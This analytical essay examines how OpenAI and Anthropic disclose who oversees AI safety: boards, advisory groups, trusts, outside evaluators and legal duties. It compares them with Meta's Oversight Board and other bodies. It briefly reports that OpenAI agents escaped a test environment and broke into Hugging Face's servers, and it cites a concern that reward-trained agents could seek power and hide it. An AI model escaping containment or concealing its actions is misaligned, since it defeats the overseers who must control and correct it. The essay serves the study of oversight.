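When Kolter became a director in August 2024, OpenAI described him as a specialist in AI safety and the robustness of machine learning, and listed Altman among his fellow committee members. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter. The announcement did not mention Altman, but readers could see by comparing the new list of members with the old one that he, Taylor and the five employees were no longer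 included. OpenAI gave no reason for the change. The Fortune article *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) said it was "seemingly made to address concerns about potential conflicts of interest".

The change in September may have been a response to the criticism in May, or the company may have planned an independent committee all along. Either way, outsiders could use the published lists to check part of what the company meant by "independent". None of the four remaining members was an OpenAI executive, and one of them, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman. Outsiders could not tell from the lists whether the four had enough time, staff or information to do the job.

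The committee also gained power. In May it could only make recommendations, but in September OpenAI said that the committee and the full board would oversee model launches, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI added that the committee had reviewed the safety tests for o1, a model it had just released, but did not publish the members' conclusions.

Kolter gave interviews about the role in November 2025. By then OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee now belongs to the foundation's board. Kolter confirmed that the committee could request delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

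Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that Kolter seemed "a good choice to be running this". He was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff, but warned that its commitments could "just be the words on paper". Calvin could judge Kolter's background because OpenAI had published Kolter's name, but he would have needed some account of what the committee had done to judge its work.

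### Paul Christiano joins

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Axios reported that he would become a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

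The announcement also includes a recusal rule for Christiano, who was still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, including OpenAI's. According to a footnote, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The rule therefore appears to cover his government work, preventing him from testing OpenAI's or its competitors' models for the government while he holds a seat at OpenAI.

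The footnote does not address the opposite conflict. Christiano may have learned about rival companies' models in his government job, and the committee may discuss how OpenAI should respond to the government. The foundation does not say whether he will withdraw from any of the committee's decisions, or who would check that he did. Still, it disclosed both the tie and a rule for dealing with it. It could not have disclosed as much about an unnamed expert without making that person easy to identify.

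In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published the same day, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He reasons that AI may soon do AI research without human help. Better systems would then build still better ones, perhaps fast enough to reach superintelligence within six months of full automation. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

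He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it rose to the occasion. He was also encouraged that the other committee members took the danger seriously. But he said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

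Some people still saw Christiano's appointment as a kind of endorsement. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" the AI safety community, and that by associating with OpenAI, Christiano was committing himself not to discuss such companies honestly. The commenter had resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre that Christiano was also part of, and cited his worldview in explaining why.

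The objection could reasonably be raised about any respected outsider on a company's committee, since his reputation helps the company whether or not his advice changes anything. The statement is some evidence against it, because few new directors begin by estimating the chance that their industry causes a catastrophe. A better test will be whether he is as frank when the committee approves a release he opposed. Outsiders could also judge him by his rule about verifiable behaviour, but they would need to know what the committee decided.

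### The chair after the 2026 security incidents

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other incidents followed. Events like these seem to give a safety committee good reason to speak in public.

Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined in September, according to a TechCrunch story that Dmytro Syzov (2026) republished in Ukrainian on the news site InternetUA. TechCrunch had asked OpenAI for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety since then, but OpenAI did not reply. According to the story, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, and the company had released one, Astra, the week before.

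The public could not tell whether the committee had examined the incidents before Astra's release or had asked for any changes. Kolter may have been active in private, and a director may have sound legal reasons to keep quiet during an investigation. Reporters knew whom to ask because the chair's name was public, but that did not oblige him to answer. In Bovens's terms, an actor is not yet accountable if nobody can get it to explain its conduct.

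After a serious incident, a committee could publish a short statement confirming that it had met and stating which questions it had examined and whether it had required changes. It could do this without revealing security details or how each member voted.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The committee of directors sees a new model late, and mostly through briefings from managers. The Safety Advisory Group works through the evidence first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as "an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders". The framework covers capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

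For each area the framework sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In the version of April 2025, a decision proceeds as follows:

1. Staff test the model and send the advisory group a report on its capabilities.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
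3. If it has crossed one, staff send a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

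The group has the authority to approve the harm scenarios that the tests are based on and to decide, in doubtful cases, whether the framework covers a particular model. It may also seek opinions from independent experts. But the leadership can reject its recommendations or decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning delay a release by failing to reach a view.

Members of the internal advisory group depend heavily on the people they advise. OpenAI's leadership appoints them and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who repeatedly advised against releases might not be reappointed, and nobody outside the company would see the change. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation that appears collective could be one person's judgement.

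The framework does not name the advisory group's members, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a list anywhere else. The group's size is also unclear. Outsiders know only that its members are drawn from "OpenAI leaders", who changed a great deal in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left that year. The public cannot tell whether any of them sat on the advisory group, or whether the group lost expertise when OpenAI broke up the team.

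Even before the 2026 departures, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* observed that OpenAI's formal governance had become more important as safety leaders left or changed jobs, "but also increasingly opaque". A former senior employee told the publication that Madry, named as head of preparedness on the first committee list, had at one point been the only person in a safety role with real power. Outsiders could follow Madry's rise and reassignment because his name and job were public, but they cannot do this for the members of the advisory group.

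There are arguments for keeping these names private. Some members probably know how a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, and a public list might attract spies and criminals as well as lobbyists. Members are also employees doing part of their job, and unlike the directors, they did not seek a public position. Publishing their roles instead of their names would address some of these concerns. If the head of product sat on the group and the head of security did not, outsiders would learn something important without learning much about either person. However, in a company where senior jobs are well known, a role often reveals the name.

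OpenAI does name some of its other advisers. In October 2025 it published the members of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (2025), outside researchers who advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. It had already been consulting many of them informally. OpenAI has a reason to publicize these experts because they lend it credibility, and their work involves few security secrets. The public still cannot find out who judges whether OpenAI's models could help someone build a biological weapon.

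Employees have somewhat better access than the public. Under the framework, OpenAI keeps records of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. An employee could therefore learn that the leadership had overruled the group. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation, and it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

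### The Mission Advisory Council

Even less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. In October 2026, dismissed employees addressed a letter to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that all three held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but did not describe what the council does.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a roster or mandate for its internal advisory group. The group's name suggests that it advises on whether the company is keeping to its mission, but it could be made up of employees, directors or outsiders, and it may have no power to decide anything. Publishing the names alone would not help much, because a reader who learned that a certain professor sat on the group still would not know which decisions to ask the professor about.

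### A letter from three dismissed employees

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote the letter about a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

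Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the abrupt dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor what its models are doing, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month could end a career the next, everyone at the company would be "left guessing where the line is".

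OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

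The employees had heard more specific reasons, at least in conversation. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

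The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled, and the employees have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct favourably. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who talks frankly to an evaluator about an unprecedented incident may think this is part of the job, while a manager may see it as a leak, especially if the company is still writing its rules. According to the letter, internal policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time".

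### Whether staff can reach an overseer

The three employees could contact the people who oversee safety. The letter refers to "every person on this email thread", so they seem to have sent it directly to members of the bodies it addresses, including the advisory group, whose roster is not public. Colleagues may know who the group's members are even if the public does not. Balesni had also been discussing his work on industry-wide monitoring commitments with board members and senior executives before he was dismissed.

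The three employees lost their jobs even though they had reached an overseer, and they wrote the letter only afterwards. They had also heard a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", but OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they could not respond to it. The replies NPR and CBS News quoted came from the company and from a research leader whose memo OpenAI shared without naming the leader. The leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the employees' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. An employee who was unsure whether to believe this would probably have preferred to hear it from Kolter, who does not work for OpenAI's management.

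An earlier case raises the same problem. Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign the 2023 staff letter, wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and later shared it with some of the directors. He says the company gave him a formal warning for sharing it, and cited the memo when it dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak. OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure. If his account is right, he knew whom to approach because the directors' names were public, but that did not protect him from his employer once he had approached them.

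Neither case involved anyone known to sit on an oversight body, so the cases do not show what would happen to a Safety Advisory Group member who opposed a release. But members of that group are employees too, and keeping their names from the public does not protect them from the management that dismissed the three researchers.

Members and staff would be safer if someone outside management had to approve the removal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could plausibly do this. Its members could read the confidential findings against Korbak, Wang and Balesni, hear their side, and announce whether the evidence supported the company's explanation, without publishing private details of anyone's conduct. Because the committee members' names are public, readers could decide how far to trust them.

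## Anthropic: a trust with published members, outside evaluators, and what the law requires

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group that can elect most of the company's directors. The trustees do not work for Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) said in July that they hold no shares in it. Management therefore has less power over them than OpenAI's leadership has over the employees on its Safety Advisory Group. For years, though, outsiders could learn more about who the trustees were than about what they could do. Anthropic published the trust agreement only in October 2026, while preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange.

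### The trustees

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees as of 21 October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

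The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Anthropic says its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

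Because the names are public, outsiders can look for evidence on both points. Cuéllar went straight from overseeing the company to working for its management. He may have been entirely independent as a trustee, but outsiders can fairly ask when he and Anthropic began discussing the job, and whether he took part in any decisions after that. A waiting period before trustees can take jobs at the company would remove most of the doubt.

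The names also let readers compare the trustees with the expertise Anthropic says in its prospectus that it wants, which is in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah fit the last three fairly well, but none of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be reasonable, since trustees pick directors and do not test models. Still, readers who assume from the trust's purpose that its members are specialists in AI risk can see from the list that most are not.

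### What the trust controls

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and Anthropic (2026) expected trading to start on 19 November. Two days before that date it filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus. The company divides control among several classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
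| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a financial stake. The trust's share has no economic value and generally gives the trust no vote except in choosing directors. The trust chooses who fills four of the board's seven seats.

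The trust's influence over Anthropic's products is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and staff decide how to build and release models. The trustees also advise the company's leaders, and Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees could then try to stop the step through the directors they elected.

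The board has its own safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from late October, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report also said that because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its control of the board has made it easier for a manager to help pick directors. The trust still has the final choice for its own four seats.

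The prospectus apparently leaves open who makes the final decision to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. An outsider who wants to question a release therefore knows who the trustees and directors are but cannot be sure that any of them approved it.

### An empty seat and a casting vote

The trust can fill a majority of the board's seats, but a vacancy can leave it without a majority of the directors. The LessWrong user loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each seat in early October, before the company filed its prospectus. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors: Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The other three were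 chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom a group of investors had elected.

Under Anthropic's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly between the trust's directors and the others, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter. The trust was supposed to control the board, but for several months it could not outvote management and investors.

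To see this, an outsider needed to know who the directors were, who had appointed each one, and the rule on ties. Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment without saying who made it, so loops had to infer by elimination that he held one of the trust's seats. A list of the trustees would not have helped, nor would the charter alone, since it does not record which seats are empty.

### How the trust can be overruled

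Critics had complained for some time that they could not judge how strong the trust was. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in an early post that Anthropic had acknowledged that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not specified how large. If the threshold was low, a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid upsetting shareholders who could strip them of their powers.

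AI Lab Watch also asked what other conditions the agreement contained. Lawyers writing about the trust had mentioned that the company, and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could enforce it, but AI Lab Watch could not tell what this meant in practice. It objected to the secrecy around these conditions. It did not insist that trustees should have unlimited power, and accepted that someone might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

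For a while, the published names of Anthropic's trustees were out of date, though people often describe this episode as a case of published names and hidden powers. Anthropic named the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, in 2023. AI Lab Watch later wrote that the company had not said who its current trustees or directors were.

AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic was keeping the terms secret because they were weak. It argued that publishing a percentage would do the company almost no harm, so the percentage had to be embarrassing. This was a reasonable suspicion but not much more, since companies keep agreements with investors private for many ordinary reasons. As a compromise, the post suggested that an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion on it. That would have protected commercial details and still given outsiders better evidence than the company's own description.

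For a long time, Anthropic did not publish its trust agreement. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism had to be in the unpublished agreement. On 22 October, when Anthropic was already courting investors, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 accompanying documents.

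Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. AI Lab Watch was therefore right that others could override the trustees, but the most likely challengers are the founders and employees rather than those its author had in mind, since strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders could not make one on a whim.

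OpenAI's staff had no formal say in 2023 and had to threaten to leave to get Altman back. Anthropic's employees have a special class of voting share, which Rijo reports they lose if they go to work for a competitor. Their votes could protect the company's mission if the trustees turned out to be careless or corrupt. But employees also own ordinary shares or hope to, so they might side with the founders against trustees who wanted to delay a very profitable model.

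The balance could shift again as the founders leave, in ways readers could not learn from the trustees' names alone. If the remaining founders cannot agree on how to use their 50.1%, those votes generally follow the votes of Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI. Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, making it harder for outside shareholders to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

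### What a roster is worth without powers

Before October 2026, outsiders could look up the trustees' expertise and some of their outside ties, but they could not tell whether any of it mattered. The same five names could have belonged to a trust that controlled the company or to one that shareholders could easily dissolve. This is a serious gap for a journalist deciding whether to question Shah about a dangerous release, because he might have had the power to replace the directors responsible or been little more than an adviser.

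The list could even mislead people about how much power the trust has. Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, lends authority to any body he joins, and people may assume he would not have joined a powerless one. That assumption has some basis, since he presumably asked to see the terms before he accepted, but the public was relying on his judgement about documents it could not read. Publishing the powers first and the names later would have been less risky for outsiders, who could at least have worked out what the trust could do.

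The prospectus has largely fixed this problem by letting outsiders check the trust's design, but it does not show how the trustees behave. One reader of AI Lab Watch's post argued that people should expect such governance structures to be mediocre until they see strong evidence otherwise, and another distinguished bodies that are ineffective by design from those that are ineffective in practice. To judge how the trust works in practice, outsiders would need to know, for instance, whether the trustees have ever refused to reappoint a director over safety, or why they left a seat empty for months.

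Trustees could explain themselves in the trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. If they describe their disagreements and decisions there, the commentary will be more useful than another biography. But the standard they would apply is vague. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had kept wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when that benefit "becomes costly".

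### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting staff from outside organisations work with internal systems and information. These evaluators see evidence that trustees and directors may get only in summary, and they can publish what they find. They are not quite an oversight body, because they cannot block a release.

Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic compared the METR employees to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. The comparison is slightly generous, because bank examiners report to a regulator that can punish the bank, and METR has no such power.

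OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding how models work. Each has an agreed area to examine. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

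Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who matter because "they tell you what you're missing", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

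Under Apollo's terms, its assessors may talk freely to employees on a list OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

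The approved list is the most worrying part of the arrangement. An employee not on it cannot raise a serious concern with Apollo without the company finding out. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, employees may decide not to contact an assessor. Keeping employees anonymous from OpenAI would help more here than publishing the assessor's name.

Anthropic and OpenAI have named the outside organisations, but neither appears to have published a list of the individuals with access. Anthropic gave the number of METR staff, six, and NPR described OpenAI's assessors only as staff from the four organisations. Leaving these people unnamed is less of a problem than having an anonymous review group inside a company, because each organisation has a reputation to protect and can answer questions about its reports. METR's November report on how far Anthropic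 was using AI to speed up model development prompted calls for regulation, and readers did not need to know which of the six had done which part of the work.

Individual names would help mainly with conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and he now sits on the OpenAI committee that would want to read its findings. The organisation's name is enough for outsiders to spot that tie, but not to spot an assessor who still owns OpenAI shares from an earlier job or is applying for a job there. Each evaluator could address this by publishing its rules on shareholdings and job offers and stating that everyone with access complies.

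### What the law requires

AI companies have legal duties to describe their governance, but few of those duties require them to name the people involved. Four sets of rules are relevant to the largest American developers.

| Rules | Names of reviewers | Description of governance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, in a public document |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
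| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No | Yes, mainly to the regulator |
| US securities rules | Directors, top executives and some others | Yes, for companies that sell shares to the public |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the most advanced AI models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe their "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. When they release one, they must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing it.

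The act does not require a company to name its reviewers or even to have a review committee. Microsoft refers to executive officers "or their delegates" and xAI refers to "risk owners", and both count, loosely, as descriptions of governance. Companies may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full version. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a company that followed its published procedure with a poorly qualified committee would not obviously have violated the act.

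New York came closer to requiring a named person. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have required developers to "designate senior personnel" responsible for complying with their safety protocols, though not necessarily to name them publicly. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's approach. It requires developers to describe their governance practices and to file information about their ownership with the state, but not to name the members of an internal safety group.

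The EU's code of practice is more specific about structure. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories whose models could pose the gravest risks agree to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing those risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking that it is adequate. They must assign these responsibilities at every level, from the board (or an independent council that does the same job) down to operational teams. They also agree to give the people responsible enough money, staff and authority.

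The full description goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code does not require a public roster. But the AI Act lets the Commission demand further information from developers, so it could ask who sat on a committee if it doubted a decision. This check works only if the Commission asks, and the public would have little way of knowing whether it had.

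Of the four sets of rules, only American securities rules require names. They exist to inform investors and have little to do with safety. A company selling shares to the public must name its directors and executive officers, summarise their recent careers, and disclose any arrangement under which someone else selected them. It must also identify the members of its audit, pay and nominating committees and explain the board's role in overseeing risk. The rules do not specifically mention safety committees, so Anthropic went slightly beyond this list when it identified Narasimhan and Liddell.

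The rules also cover voting trusts. If one holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares, the company must both name the trustees and outline their powers. Anthropic's trust seems to qualify because it holds all of Class T, but the company may disagree, since it filed the trust agreement under the number for additional documents rather than the one for voting trust agreements.

Listed companies must also report a director's departure within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement known to the company's executives, the report must describe it, and any letter the director wrote about it becomes public. This rule did not apply when Kreps left Anthropic's board in May, because the company was still private. It would now apply if Narasimhan or Liddell resigned over an unsafe release, but not if a trustee did, or an employee on an internal review group, who is likely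 to have seen the test results first.

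## Meta's Oversight Board and the Federal Reserve: whether to publish who said what

A company that names the members of an oversight body can still hide how each voted and what each argued. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its roster but does not reveal which members decided a particular case. The US Federal Reserve names the people who set interest rates, publishes their votes and, five years later, releases a nearly complete record of what they said.

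Economists have studied the Fed's records closely because the members of its rate-setting committee were surprised to learn in 1993 that the records existed. These studies are the best evidence on what happens to a group of experts when outsiders can link opinions to names.

| Body | Roster | Who decided a given case | Individual votes | Who said what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Public | Secret | Secret; dissents appear unsigned | Secret |
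| World Trade Organization panels | Public | Public | Secret; dissents appear unsigned | Secret |
| Federal Reserve, before late 1993 | Public | Public | Public | Secret |
| Federal Reserve, since then | Public | Public | Public | Public after five years |
| Bank of England, since 2015 | Public | Public | Public | Second day of each meeting only, after eight years |

### Unnamed panels on a named board

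Under the Oversight Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members' names will be public, but the board may keep the membership of individual panels anonymous "to ensure the safety and independent judgment of panel members". The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) are stricter, ruling out the release of panelists' names with a decision and giving only safety and security as the reason.

According to the bylaws and the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), a standard case proceeds as follows:

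1. A committee of members selects the case.
2. Five members join the panel, mostly at random, but at least one must come from the region that the content mainly affects.
3. The panelists declare any conflicts of interest, study the file and deliberate in private. All five must vote.
4. One of them drafts a decision with reasons, including any dissenting views.
5. The whole board reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.
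6. The board publishes the decision.

The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 case in which the board required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. The board published its decision and reasoning, but not the names of the five members who heard the case.

The regional rule weakens this protection. If the board had 21 members, three from each of its seven regions, a reader of a decision about India would know that at least one of the three members from that region had sat on the panel. If only one member came from that region, the reader could name a panelist with near certainty. A government can therefore most easily identify the members who most need protection from it.

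Keeping the panel secret also does not stop a government from punishing the whole board. In June 2023 the board recommended that Meta suspend the accounts of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, over a video in which he threatened opponents with violence. Days later Cambodia barred 22 board members from the country. A government can do much worse than that to a member who lives or has family in the country, so the board's concern about safety is reasonable.

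The charter's other reason for anonymity is to protect panelists' independent judgement, but neither the charter nor the rulebook has a rule that keeps their names from Meta, which built the software that assigns the panels. Members have other protection from the company. The trustees can't remove them because of how they decided a case, and their pay can't depend on the outcome. Members who have fulfilled their contracts can renew their three-year terms more or less automatically, up to nine years in total. The one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group give its members much less security.

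The board's best-known critics have mostly complained about its powers. In 2020 academics and campaigners set up a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board, because they thought the official one had too narrow a remit and would start work too late for that year's American election. But the anonymity of the panels is also a problem. Outsiders cannot check whether a member with a conflict of interest withdrew, because the board generally withholds the names of non-participants too. They also cannot tell whether a particular member dissents in every case about hate speech or never dissents at all.

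The panel's anonymity matters less in standard cases, because the whole Oversight Board reviews each draft and its members can reasonably share responsibility. In urgent cases, a panel of five decides without a vote of the full board, and the public never learns their names. The board could name the panel members after a few years, as some clinical trials do with their safety monitors.

Dissenting panelists remain anonymous, but in exchange the bylaws guarantee that their views will appear in the decision. Members may comment on decisions only in joint statements, so a dissenter cannot explain the disagreement to a reporter or campaign for a change in policy. A member bound by rules like these could listen to a whistleblower but could not speak publicly about a case afterwards.

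### Unsigned opinions in international tribunals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) names the people who hear a dispute between governments but not the author of any opinion. Article 14.3 of its rules on settling disputes makes individual panelists' opinions in a report anonymous. Article 17.11 does the same for the Appellate Body, which heard appeals until 2019, when it lost the members it needed to function. A dissent might therefore appear as the view of "one member of the panel". The International Court of Justice, by contrast, lists the judges who voted for and against each part of a ruling.

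The argument for the WTO's rule is that panelists may have to rule against their own government, or against one that can influence a later appointment. If the opinion is unsigned, the government has no proof of how a panelist voted.

Unsigned opinions give members only limited protection. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, and cited rulings by groups of judges that had included him. The rulings did not show what Chang himself had argued, but American officials held him responsible for the joint result, which is the unfairness Bovens warns about. A single long term with no reappointment would have protected Chang better than unsigned opinions did.

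An AI company could copy the WTO by naming its reviewers and publishing any dissent unsigned. Outsiders would learn that the reviewers had disagreed and why. However, the reviewers' managers would probably still know who wrote the dissent.

### The Fed's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members when every post is filled. Seven are governors based in Washington, and twelve are presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. All take part in the discussion, but only twelve vote at any meeting.

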